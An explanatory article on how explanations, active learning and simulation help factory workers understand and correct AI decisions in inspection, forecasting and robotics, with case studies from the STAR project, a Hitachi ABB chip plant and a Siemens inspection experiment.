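# Explanations, active learning and simulation for letting factory workers understand and correct AI decisions

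## AI decisions on the factory floor and the worker's part in them

Manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) to separate good parts from defective ones, forecast demand, predict machine faults and steer robots. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which engineers fit to past examples and which then return a score, a class or a forecast for each new case. These outputs often take effect only when a worker acts on them. Here, "worker" means anyone at the plant who acts on an AI output, including inspectors, machine operators, maintenance technicians and production planners. Researchers have tried to give workers real influence over AI decisions with three techniques: explanations of what an output is based on; active learning, in which an algorithm picks the cases a person should label; and simulation of parts and processes.

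*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey, where a robot arm carries a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of each cooker hood. A detection model marks suspect regions on the operator's screen, and an alert sounds. The detector was about 85% accurate against ground-truth inspections. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the backlit icons of the control panel resemble surface defects. The operator checks every marked region by eye and makes the accept-or-reject decision.

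When the system draws a box around a harmless icon, the operator needs to know why the alarm was raised, have a way to overrule it, and have that correction affect later decisions. The box partly explains the alarm by showing where the suspected defect is. The operator can overrule the alarm by accepting the hood, but this alone does not change the model, so the next white hood may well set off the same alarm. At Silverline, the engineers worked on improving the model's detection with an anti-glare lens and new training images.

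Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, describe a general problem: quality engineers already know which flags are false alarms, but existing systems give them no way to put that knowledge into the model. They write that in regulated industries a change can take weeks to months of escalation, retraining and revalidation. Here, a correction means a worker's recorded judgement that an AI output, or the reason given for it, is wrong. The feedback channel is the interface, record and procedure by which the correction reaches someone or something that can act on it.

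### Four kinds of decision and what their errors cost

In visual inspection, an inspector or line operator acts on the model's decision. A false alarm leads to a second inspection or a good part being scrapped. A missed defect moves on to the next station or to the customer, and it usually costs more the further it gets. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, which reports an experiment with workers at a Siemens factory, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) also treat a missed defect as the more serious error. To show how large the costs can be, Abbas and colleagues cite the USD 51 billion that carmakers paid in warranty claims in 2023. That sum must also include design faults and parts that wore out early, so it is an upper limit on what better inspection could save.

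Accuracy is a poor measure of an inspection model because defects are rare. If one part in a hundred is defective, a model that passes every part is right 99% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good parts passed and the share of defective parts rejected, is 50%. A trained model can also become less accurate after installation because of drift, a change in parts, lighting or process such as a new component variant or a recalibrated camera.

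In forecasting and planning, a production planner or logistician makes the decision. A forecast that is too high leaves the plant with surplus stock, and one that is too low leads to shortages. Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications*, studied this problem with data from a European manufacturer that serves the car industry. They point out that planners sometimes have information that the model lacks, such as news of an upcoming extraordinary event, and adjust the forecast by hand. They recommend recording each adjustment and its reason, so that someone can later compare it with what happened. They also hold planners responsible for their decisions regardless of the forecast, which is a good reason to show planners what the forecast is based on.

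Fault prediction gives a maintenance technician an alarm or an estimate of a machine's remaining life. Acting on a false alarm means stopping a sound machine and discarding a usable component, while ignoring a true alarm risks a breakdown mid-shift. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether the technician was right to replace a component, because nobody can observe whether it would have failed.

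Decisions about robot movement leave the worker the least time to respond. In the design by Rožanec and colleagues, a model predicts a person's path from cameras or body-worn sensors and helps decide whether a mobile robot should speed up, slow down or stop. A needless stop reduces output, and failing to stop can injure someone. Nobody can review such a decision before it takes effect, so engineers have to build protection into the cell. At Silverline, Ünal and colleagues used speed limits, marked zones, collision checks against a model of the cell and a hardware emergency stop. The software also flags low-confidence predictions before they become robot commands. Operators still need to know what the robot is doing. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) cites studies that call for visible system status. It also reports concerns that fear of failure can lower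 productivity.

### Explanation, active learning and simulation

An explanation is information, shown with an AI output, about what that output is based on. For images it is often a heatmap marking the regions that most influenced the model or that differ most from a good part. For a demand forecast it may be a ranking of the factors behind the number. Rožanec, Montini and colleagues (2023) argue in *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* that a good explanation covers the reasons for the output and its context, such as the model's training data, in a form that suits its audience. Showing an explanation gives the worker something to compare with the part in hand, but does not change the model's accuracy.

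Active learning is training in which an algorithm chooses which unlabelled cases a person should label. It makes sense when the model can improve from the answers, unlabelled cases are plentiful, and people have time to label only a few of them. It differs from referral, in which a case goes to a worker because an automatic decision would be too risky, whether or not the model learns from it. The two often pick the same parts, but a model can be confident and wrong about a new product variant. A referral rule based on uncertainty would not send that part to a worker, even though its label would be valuable for training.

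A simulation is any program that generates data or outcomes resembling those of the real process. It can produce synthetic images of defects that rarely occur on a good line, let a planner try out a decision before taking it, or let a robot learn by trial and error without wearing out the hardware. A digital twin is a simulation kept up to date with data from a particular machine, line or worker. Models trained in simulation are still difficult to transfer to the real plant, as Rožanec and colleagues acknowledge.

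### Trust, reliance and why more trust is not the goal

Trust is a worker's attitude towards the system, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is whether the worker follows the AI's output. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), whose participants were not factory workers, people rated their trust in the AI across 392 trials and chose between delegating fully, verifying its work and refusing its help. Trust correlated only moderately with delegation (rank correlation 0.52), and in 79.3% of the high-trust trials people still verified the AI's work or refused its help. High trust scores on a questionnaire are therefore little guide to how often workers check the AI's output.

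Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong outputs, and under-reliance is overruling right ones. With the white hoods, the operator needs to tell alarms caused by icons from alarms caused by real scratches, so simply raising or lowering trust would not be enough. An operator who believed every alarm would reject good hoods because of their icons, while one who had learned to dismiss every alarm near the control panel would eventually pass a hood with a real scratch there.

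Understanding a model better can also give users good reason to trust it less. In *Seeing through the Eyes of AI* (2026), users looked inside a neural network through augmented reality. Several reported trusting it more afterwards, one of them because they better understood its limitations. Another trusted it less, having "discovered more problems". Someone who knows where a model fails is better placed to overrule it, even though their lower trust would count as a failure of the tool on a questionnaire.

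Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026) argue in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* that telling operators how uncertain a system is achieves nothing if they are not allowed to act on it. They treat the power to override the system as a basic requirement.

### How the three techniques came together

Explanation, active learning and simulation can each be used alone. *STARdom* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single design that combines them, tailored to demand forecasting. Its argument is roughly that a forecast that drives a decision needs an explanation, but whether the explanation helps is unknown until users respond to it. Because users are reluctant to respond, the system should ask only where an answer would be most useful, and it can use active learning to choose those questions. Simulation is included because some cases, such as rarely ordered products, produce too little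 data.

The team built only part of the design, with forecasting models, explanations, recommendations for transporting goods and an interface for feedback, but no active learning or simulation module. A version of the forecasting models ran in production, but the newest models and the other components did not.

The 2022 architecture extended the design to visual inspection and to robots that share space with people. It came out of two EU-funded projects, one of them STAR ("Safe and Trusted Human Centric Artificial Intelligence in Future Manufacturing Lines"). Rožanec and colleagues state that they implemented its components separately and did not deploy them in production. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's own account up to December 2023, the partners later deployed STAR technologies in three pilots. The account lists increased trust among the project's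 impacts but includes no measurement of it, and higher trust would be a benefit only where the systems deserved it.

Both designs are described as contributions to "Industry 5.0". The name is a response to "Industry 4.0", the programme of connected, data-driven factories launched at the Hannover trade fair in 2011. The European Commission adopted the newer term in a 2021 document. It refers to manufacturing that aims to be sustainable, resilient and human-centric (designed around workers' needs and abilities). Industry 5.0 is a policy programme that sets goals for European industry, and it provides no evidence that factories which keep workers in the loop make better products or treat workers better. Pereira and colleagues report that reviews of the field find a persistent gap between its frameworks and their empirical validation. They themselves found no publicly documented, validated system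 that links live sensing of workers' condition, operational decisions and workers' feedback.

### One part's way through the modules

The 2022 architecture consists of modules that exchange data through a common store and a user interface. Six of them matter most to a worker who wants to understand or correct an output.

| Module | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Stored data; cases from active learning | Forecasts or classifications, to the worker and to the explanation and simulated reality modules |
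| Explanation | The forecast and information about the model | Explanations suited to the worker's role; input for decision options |
| Simulated reality | Forecasts | Synthetic cases for active learning; scenarios for decision options; simulated outcomes for the worker |
| Decision options | Forecasts, explanations, scenarios, stored expert knowledge | Recommended courses of action |
| Active learning | Stored and synthetic cases; the worker's answers | Questions to the worker |
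| Feedback | Ratings, opinions and labels; silence can also count as a signal | Stored responses that the other modules can use |

"Forecasting" here includes judging whether a part is defective. The Philips plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, supplied images to STAR, and the path of one of its shavers shows how the modules should work together. The plant prints the company logo on each shaver, and the print may come out good, doubled or interrupted.

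In the inspection scheme that Rožanec and colleagues set out in 2023, a camera photographs each shaver and a forecasting module gives it a score for each of three classes. The system sorts the shaver automatically if a score is high enough and refers it to an inspector if the result is too uncertain. This cut-off requires calibrated scores, which match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the parts given a 20% probability of being defective are in fact defective. Raw model scores are not automatically calibrated, so a threshold that suits one model may be too low for its successor.

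The inspector in STAR's prototype saw a good print, the print to be checked and a hint about where a fault might be. Hints included a heatmap from the explanation module and the most similar labelled image. The inspector labelled the print, and the feedback module stored the answer. The active learning module searched the other unlabelled images for those whose labels were expected to improve the model most, and these also went to the inspector.

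In this case, simulated reality is used to generate images of faulty prints for a training set that has few real ones. It also adds synthetic images to the inspector's queue, because attention drops during long runs of good prints and a planted defect shows whether the inspector is still looking. The decision options module contributes little when the choice is to pass or reject. It was more useful in the forecasting prototype, where it proposed courses of action to logisticians and let them enter their own if none suited.

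When an inspector presses the button to disagree with the model, this immediately decides what happens to that shaver. It affects later shavers only after engineers next retrain the model, and only if the inspector's label is in the data they use. For this task, the STAR researchers preferred models that engineers retrain and redeploy as a whole because they were more accurate than models that update with each new example.

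### Who teaches whom

For Rožanec and colleagues, the appeal of combining active learning with explanations is that people teach the machine through active learning and learn from it through explanations. The first part is close to literal, because the inspector's labels enter the training data and retraining alters the model's parameters to fit them, whether the labels are right or wrong.

A heatmap can lead an inspector to an overlooked flaw, and over many parts it can show which features tend to mislead the model. In both cases the inspector has to check the marked region against the part, because the heatmap alone shows only what influenced the model or what differs from the model's learned representation of a good part. A new operator at Silverline who took each marked icon for a defect would learn the detector's mistake.

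Explanations can also bias the corrections workers give. An inspector who sees the model's heatmap before judging a part may look mainly where it points. The inspector's labels will then agree with the model more often than independent labels would, and retraining on them will carry that bias into the next version. A plant can test for this by having inspectors label some parts without the heatmap and comparing the two sets of labels.

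## Producing an explanation that a worker can check

The data behind an AI output limits what an explanation can contain, and the worker's time limits how much is worth showing. An inspector checking a shaver has a few seconds to look at the spot a heatmap marks, while a process engineer can spend days following up a list of suspicious machine readings. Production planners fall in between. Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions for smart production* that checking an explanation has to take planners much less time than making the plan by hand.

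| Data | Explanation | What it shows | What the worker can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a part | Grad-CAM heatmap | Regions that raised the model's score for a class | Whether there is a flaw at the marked spot |
| Photograph of a part | Anomaly map | Regions that differ from good parts | Whether the difference matters |
| Photograph of a part | Most similar labelled part | An earlier part and its label | Whether both parts have the same flaw |
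| Machine readings | Shapley values | Each reading's share of the prediction | Whether the reading is correct and out of the ordinary |
| Machine settings | Counterfactual | A change that would alter the prediction | Whether the change is possible, and what a trial run gives |
| Past demand and economic data | Ranked concepts with related news | Which factors weighed most in the forecast | Whether the planner knows something newer |
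| Orders, parts and constraints | Table of results and broken constraints | Why the software prefers a plan | Whether the constraints still hold today |

Grad-CAM and Shapley values describe the model's calculation. A similar labelled part can help an inspector judge a flagged part, but it doesn't explain why the model flagged that part.

### Images

Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works with convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model that passes a picture through successive layers of small filters. The last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids called feature maps. Each cell of a grid holds a number for how strongly the network responded to one learned pattern in that part of the picture. The method then takes four steps:

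1. The engineer chooses the class to explain, c, such as "double print", and reads off the network's score for it, yᶜ.
2. For each feature map Aᵏ, the program calculates how much the score would change if each cell changed slightly. It averages the result over all Z cells to get one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

3. It adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces negative totals with zero (the function ReLU):

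$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

4. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the photograph and lays it over the picture in colour.

Suppose one map responds to doubled edges and has a weight of 0.8, and another responds to clean edges and has a weight of −0.3. A cell with responses of 2 and 1 gets 1.6 − 0.3 = 1.3 and appears bright. A cell with responses of 0 and 2 gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so it stays dark.

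The heatmap therefore shows which regions raised the score for that one class. It is coarse because ResNet-18, which the STAR team used to extract image features, reduces a standard image of 224 by 224 pixels to grids of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a hairline scratch appears as a broad blob. Many programs also rescale each heatmap so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, which makes weak evidence look as vivid as strong evidence. Using the same colour scale for every heatmap avoids this problem.

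Making an anomaly map starts with images of good parts. Rožanec and colleagues used DRAEM, which they describe as training an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and redraws it, on images without defects. Because the network learns to draw only good parts, it tends to fill in the gap when it receives an image of an interrupted logo. Subtracting the redrawn image from the original then leaves a large difference at the gap. A threshold separates the differences worth marking from ordinary noise. Other methods, such as PatchCore, compare small patches of the image with stored patches from good parts, without redrawing it.

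The map marks anything unusual, including harmless things such as a new label, a reflection or a drop of water. If the training pictures contain few white hoods, the icons on those hoods will stand out too. The map can also miss a flaw if the network reproduces it accurately. The map shows the basis for the decision when a part passes or fails on the anomaly score itself, but when a separate classifier makes the decision, the map is a second assessment of the part.

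For the third hint, STAR's program searched the labelled images for the one most like the part under inspection and displayed it with its label. It measured likeness with the structural similarity index, which compares two image areas x and y by average brightness (μ), contrast (σ) and how their pixels vary together (σₓᵧ):

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

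The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable when the denominator is close to zero, and identical areas score 1. Because the index compares pixels in the same position, a small shift of the part can change which image scores highest. The display is easy to understand because the inspector only compares two pictures. People who tried STAR's prototype labelled most accurately with it, though more slowly. The method depends on the earlier label being right and on the collection containing a comparable case.

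None of the three hints proves that a part is defective. On a white hood at Silverline, a heatmap or an anomaly map could mark the control panel icons, as the detector's box did. Showing the operator an earlier white hood with the same icons and the label "good" would give them a better reason to dismiss the alarm.

### Machine readings and Shapley values

When a model predicts scrap from temperatures and pressures, an explanation can't highlight a spot on the part for the worker to look at. The usual explanation instead assigns each reading a share of the prediction. Shapley values, from game theory, are one way to calculate these shares, and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is the standard method for applying them to models.

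A hypothetical model predicts 2% scrap at baseline, 5% with high temperature alone, 3% with high pressure alone and 10% with both. Together, the two readings add 8 percentage points, but how those points are split depends on which reading is added first. If temperature comes first, it adds 3 points (from 2 to 5) and pressure then adds 5 (from 5 to 10). If pressure comes first, it adds 1 point and temperature then adds 7. Averaging over both orders gives temperature (3 + 7) / 2 = 5 points and pressure (1 + 5) / 2 = 3 points.

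With N readings, the same averaging gives reading j the value

$$\varphi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[f_x(S\cup\{j\})-f_x(S)\big]$$

Here F is the set of all readings and S is any group of them that leaves out j. The term fₓ(S) is the model's average prediction given only the readings in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the readings in S come before j. The values add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the model's average prediction. A direct calculation needs 2ᴺ estimates for N readings, which is impossible when there are thousands of them, but faster methods exist for particular types of model.

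A worker could easily misread these numbers as the effect of changing one setting. In the example, returning only the temperature to normal lowers predicted scrap from 10% to 3%, a drop of 7 points, but temperature's credit is 5. The two differ because high temperature and high pressure together add 4 points more to predicted scrap than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley method splits those 4 points equally between them.

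*Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025) raises two further objections to Shapley values. They do not account for the order of the process steps, even though an early fault can affect everything after it. They also do not account for how far a reading lies from its normal state, which is usually the first thing a technician wants to know. A display can partly make up for this by printing the normal range next to each reading.

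The values can also leave a worker with little to check. *Local Post-Hoc Explanations for Predictive Process Monitoring in Manufacturing* (2020) calculates them for process experts and production planners. In one of its cases, the model correctly predicted that a product would fail inspection. Planned setup time and the number of process steps lowered the predicted chance of passing only slightly, and all the other factors raised it a little. The prediction seems to have come mostly from the model's starting value, so the explanation identified no clear cause.

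### A semiconductor factory that acted on the explanation

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) tested Shapley values at a Hitachi ABB Power Grids factory in Lenzburg, Switzerland. Each transistor chip there goes through 200 processes, and only an electrical test at the end shows whether it is good. The company supplied records of 1,197 production batches, containing about 1.8 million chips, with 3,614 parameters per batch. The researchers trained a model of many small decision trees to predict each batch's yield, the share of chips that pass. To protect company data, they report yield on a scale from 0 for the worst batch to 100 for the best.

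Each parameter's score was its average absolute Shapley value over the batches, and each process's score was the sum of its parameters' scores. An implantation process scored highest at 4.18, followed by an etching process at 2.30, while 159 of the 200 processes scored below 0.1.

The engineers could not act on this ranking because the parameters in both processes were measurements that nobody could set directly. The engineers suggested that the measurements might depend on which machine did the work, so the team averaged the Shapley values by machine. One implantation machine averaged +2.40 and the other two −13.40 and −11.42. The etching machines differed just as widely. The proposed remedy was to send the wafers (the silicon slices from which chips are cut) to the better machines.

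The factory tried this on a new batch of 24 wafers, divided into four groups of six. Everything except the machines in these two processes stayed the same.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

The 47.8-point gain compares the worst machines with the best. Compared with average past production, the loss of chips fell by 21.7%, a fairer estimate of what the factory could expect. The etching process had ranked second but accounted for nearly all of the improvement. According to Senoner and colleagues, the ranking reflects how often the factory had used each bad machine, and a chip ruined by one machine cannot be ruined again by the other. A high rank is therefore a good reason to investigate a process, but it does not predict how much fixing that process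 will reduce losses.

The factory's experts then suggested physical causes. The two poor implantation machines were prone to particles that make chips fail, and one type of etching machine scratched wafers while loading them. On a second product, the company changed two other etching processes that its usual tools had not identified, and the loss fell by 51.3%. That figure compares one period with the next, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed.

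Senoner and colleagues warn that the method relies on correlations and that only an experiment can show whether a change works. The method also cannot find a cause that never varied. If an oven always runs too hot, the records contain no cooler batches for comparison. The users in Lenzburg were engineers who could discuss the results and run a trial, which an operator in the middle of a shift cannot do.

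Engineers can also ask for a model that is simple enough to read. In a case reported in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), engineers at another chip manufacturer wanted a small decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the readings. Researchers used an accurate neural network to guide the tree's training, which improved the tree's performance by about 13%. The most important factors in the tree were certain pressures and acid concentrations, and the time since the last cleaning. An engineer began controlling some of these more tightly, and the number of wafers within specification rose by 1.3%.

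### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation gives the worker a change that would have led to a different output. To find one, a program searches for the input closest to the real one for which the model's prediction meets a chosen target. If the plant in the invented example accepts up to 5% scrap, either normal temperature, which would have given 3%, or normal pressure, which would have given 5%, meets the target.

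The search has to be limited to things the worker can change. If the mould needs high pressure to fill, the operator should see only the temperature option. At Hitachi ABB, the person scheduling wafers could not have used a counterfactual with a lower particle count, but could have acted the same day on one with a different machine. Rožanec and colleagues require explanations in general to focus on what the person can do to change the outcome. The same prediction may therefore need different counterfactuals for an operator, a maintenance technician and a buyer.

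A range is often more practical than a single value. *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) first selects the settings that matter most in injection moulding. It then plots how the prediction changes as one setting varies and the others stay fixed, and uses these curves to recommend a range for each setting to experts at the plant. Both the ranges and the counterfactuals describe the model, so the plant has to run a trial to find out whether the machine responds in the same way.

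### Forecasts and production plans

Planners work with quantities they cannot inspect, such as next quarter's demand for a car part. The STAR team ranked the inputs that mattered most to each demand forecast using a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the forecasting model. The team then replaced the technical names of the inputs with plain concepts such as "car demand" or "unemployment". The planner sees the concepts in the right order of importance without seeing sensitive details of the model. However, the plain names are less precise, and "unemployment" could refer to any of several statistics, countries and months.

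Rožanec, Trajkova and colleagues (2022), in *Enriching Artificial Intelligence Explanations with Knowledge Fragments*, describe how the system adds context. Each concept has a set of keywords, which an online service matches to Wikipedia topics. The program then looks for news reports on similar topics. In one version it scores the match between two sets of topics, A and B, by the Jaccard distance:

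$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The distance ranges from 0 for two sets with the same topics to 1 for two sets with no topics in common. The system also lists keywords from the news and public datasets that might improve later forecasts.

The researchers evaluated explanations for 56 products over three months. They compared the precision of two versions, meaning the share of displayed items that related to the model's inputs, and neither version was more precise throughout. The version that used the Jaccard distance had the lowest precision for news events (0.95) and keywords (0.71), while the other version had the lowest for datasets (0.56). Precision does not measure whether an event affected demand or whether a planner found it useful. The forecasting model does not use the news reports, so a planner should read them as background and not as reasons for the forecast.

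Some errors are easy to spot, such as when the service matched "Purchasing Managers' Index", an economic indicator, to the manager of a Gaelic games team. Repetition could be a bigger nuisance in daily use. When the system showed one news event per forecast, only 30% to 38% of the entries were distinct, so planners would often have seen the same story under several products.

A production plan needs another kind of explanation because an optimiser produces it by searching through possible schedules. Shapley values divide a model's prediction among its inputs, and there is no predictive model here unless someone builds one to imitate the optimiser. Heider and colleagues also judged from pilot work that their planners would need extensive training to use SHAP. They gave a 31-question questionnaire to all 11 planners responsible for a multinational manufacturer's German sites, with researchers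 available to clear up ambiguities. The questions covered repairing a schedule after a late delivery and drawing up the regular daily plan.

Six planners said they would not trust a repaired schedule without further information, and eight said the same about the daily plan. Planners could choose more than one format for the information: eight preferred tables, five preferred bullet points and two preferred graphs. Seven wanted to see the best three plans. Eight wanted to know why the software recommended a plan that might break a constraint. Nine wanted the account of the search to be no longer than a tooltip, the small box that opens when the pointer rests on an item.

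Eight of the 11 also asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, which seems to conflict with the wish for a tooltip. A plant could satisfy both by giving the description once, in training or documentation, and keeping the daily display short. One planner similarly suggested that the system log a full record without displaying it. Most also wanted a warning when the software found its best plan just before its computing time ran out, since a longer run might find a better one.

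This is what one team said it wanted before using the new system. It is a sensible basis for a first version, but it does not show that the planners would make better decisions with the system.

### Text written by language models

A ranking of Shapley values is hard to read, so developers can add a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, to explain the prediction in a sentence. The LLM can put the prediction and the values from another method into words, or it can analyze the photograph or readings itself and give its own reasons.

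In the invented scrap example, an accurate sentence would say that predicted scrap is 8 points above baseline, with 5 points attributed to high temperature and 3 to high pressure. The LLM could instead write that overheating has degraded the plastic. An operator would find this plausible, and it might be true, but the data contain nothing about the state of the plastic. The LLM can also swap a plus and a minus sign or present a correlation as a cause, and the sentence will read just as smoothly. When the LLM gives reasons for its own verdict on a photograph, the worker has no separate values to check them against.

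Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents what the model computes. They argue that explanations produced after the fact are often unfaithful, partly because a simple explanation that completely matched a complex model would make the model unnecessary. They would rather have experts check the model's outputs against established knowledge and real results.

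This is persuasive for visual inspection, where the worker can look at the part. It is less helpful to a technician who must decide now whether to replace a bearing, because the real result comes too late. An explanation can still be good enough there if what it leaves out would not change the decision. For text explanations, the safest design inserts the numbers and reading names into fixed sentences. If an LLM writes more freely, the screen should show the original values beside its text, and a program can check that every number and reading matches them.

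### Checks before release

Engineers can test an explanation by changing the evidence it displays. For images, they replace the region marked by a heatmap with matching pixels from a good part and run the model again. If the region mattered, the defect score should fall more than it does when they replace a random region of the same size. They should avoid using a black patch, because the model may react to the patch itself. For machine readings, they replace the top-ranked reading with a typical value, which lowers the prediction from 10% to 3% in the scrap example. For text, they change one of the values given to the LLM and check whether the sentence changes to match.

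Another check is to damage the model on purpose and see whether its explanations change, as they should if they reflect what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly assigned labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) recounts that only two of the tested methods, one of them plain Grad-CAM, passed fully. The others produced very similar heatmaps whether or not the network had learned anything. Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper version that adds fine pixel detail, failed.

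Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of these failures may come from the test images and not from the methods. When an image shows only a digit on an empty background, the heatmaps of a trained and an untrained network may well look alike because there is nothing else to mark. A logo on a plain shaver housing has the same problem. Engineers should therefore run the check on their own images and include some with distracting features, such as icons or reflections. A method that passes may still mark the wrong place on a particular part.

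The explanation should also stay nearly the same under small changes that do not matter to the part. To test this, an engineer can photograph the same part several times, moving it a few millimetres and varying the light within its normal range, then align the pictures and measure how much the marked regions overlap. If the marked region shifts while the model's score stays the same, the explanation is unreliable. If the score changes as well, the model needs improvement before anyone explains it to a worker. For displays of similar parts, the engineer can check whether the program keeps retrieving parts with the same label.

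For machine readings, engineers can repeat the analysis with a different type of model. When Senoner and colleagues did this at Hitachi ABB, the second model ranked the processes in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93) and led to the same choice of machines. The result therefore did not depend on one algorithm, but both models were trained on the same records, so any error in those records would have affected both.

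## Testing whether explanations improve workers' decisions

An explanation can pass every technical check without improving workers' decisions. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give comparable workers the same AI outputs with and without the explanation, then compare their errors. Senoner and colleagues did this with Siemens factory workers in 2021 and released the results as a preprint in 2024.

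### The Siemens experiment

The experiment ran from 29 June to 8 July 2021 at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. All 56 people available on one shift took part, including manufacturing employees, quality engineers and team leaders. They knew the products and had experience in quality control. Using a screen modelled on the factory's inspection software, each worker looked at 200 photographs of printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each board. The photographs showed 43 good and 7 defective boards of each of four types, so 28 of the 200 had a missing, wrong or faulty component.

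The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of two displays. Both showed a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The second display also had a heatmap marking where the board seemed to differ from a good one. All the workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often. The scores were the same in both displays, so only the heatmap or chance could explain a difference between the groups.

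| Measure | Score only | Score plus heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct AI outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Time per board | 5.01 s | 4.88 s | – |

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points (standard error 2.2, 95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 12). It raised the share of defects found by 11 points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 18). The heatmap clearly helped these workers, but 48 people are too few to show precisely how much. The abstract's "five-fold decrease" in errors compares the median workers, while the mean balanced error rate fell about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%. The difference in speed was not statistically significant.

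These rates imply that the AI found 26 of the 28 defects and wrongly flagged 3 of the 172 good boards, so five of its 200 outputs were wrong. The figures for overruling wrong outputs are therefore based on the same five boards for every worker. The percentages are consistent with groups of 26 workers with the heatmap and 22 without. If those were the group sizes, the heatmap group followed a wrong output 4 times out of 130 and the other group 15 times out of 110. One or two boards that were hard to judge could account for much of that difference.

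Most of the improvement came from workers overruling fewer correct outputs. Of the 195 correct outputs, workers with only a score overruled about 13 on average, and those with a heatmap about 3. Of the five wrong outputs, workers with only a score followed 0.7 on average, and those with a heatmap 0.2. Heatmaps thus prevented about ten errors per worker by reducing under-reliance and only about half an error by reducing over-reliance. This is plausible, because an inspector who sees a low score without a location has to search the whole board, and may well approve it if nothing turns up within a few seconds.

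### What the AI achieved without workers

The AI alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% at the cut-off of 90. Workers with heatmaps beat it by only 0.7 points, and workers with just the score fell 7 points short. Missing one more of the 28 defective boards would have lowered balanced accuracy by 1.8 points, which is more than the heatmap group's advantage over the AI. Senoner and colleagues stress that 73.1% of the heatmap group did better than the AI, but most of those workers can only have been slightly better.

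Workers with heatmaps caught nearly all the defects that the AI had missed, but they approved about two of the 26 that it had correctly flagged. They therefore found the same share of defects as the AI and outperformed it only by rejecting fewer good boards. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the score alone helped or harmed workers' performance.

The main results exclude eight of the 56 workers, six because they did not finish within 35 minutes and two because they approved every board. The researchers had set these exclusion rules in advance, and the result held with all 56 included. But a plant can't leave its slowest inspectors out of its quality figures, so it should expect results closer to those for the full group.

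The defect rate was 14%, far higher than these workers would normally see. Senoner and colleagues argue that this matters little because both groups saw the same boards. That makes the comparison fair, but the heatmap could still have a larger or smaller effect on a line where defects are rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare.

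The workers also did the task only once, for about 17 minutes at five seconds a board, so we can't tell whether they would still check the marked spots after six months or would have stopped looking anywhere else. Rožanec and colleagues report that people in the STAR project's labelling experiments labelled less accurately over time, which they attribute to fatigue.

Suppose a plant inspects 1,000 parts, 10 of them defective, and the rates from Zug apply there unchanged.

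| Inspection by | Defects found (of 10) | Good parts rejected (of 990) | Share of rejected parts that are defective | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker with score | 8.2 | about 48 | 15% | 84 minutes |
| Worker with score and heatmap | 9.3 | about 4 | 70% | 81 minutes |
| AI alone | 9.3 | about 17 | 35% | none |

Adding the heatmap is an easy choice for a plant whose inspectors already look at a score. The plant would find one more defect and reject 44 fewer good parts, with no extra inspection time. The choice is harder for a plant that could automate the decision, because having an inspector use the heatmap would take 81 minutes to save 13 good parts from rejection, or a little over six minutes per part. That is worthwhile if a rejected part is scrapped and costs more than six minutes of labour, but not if a colleague can recheck it in one minute.

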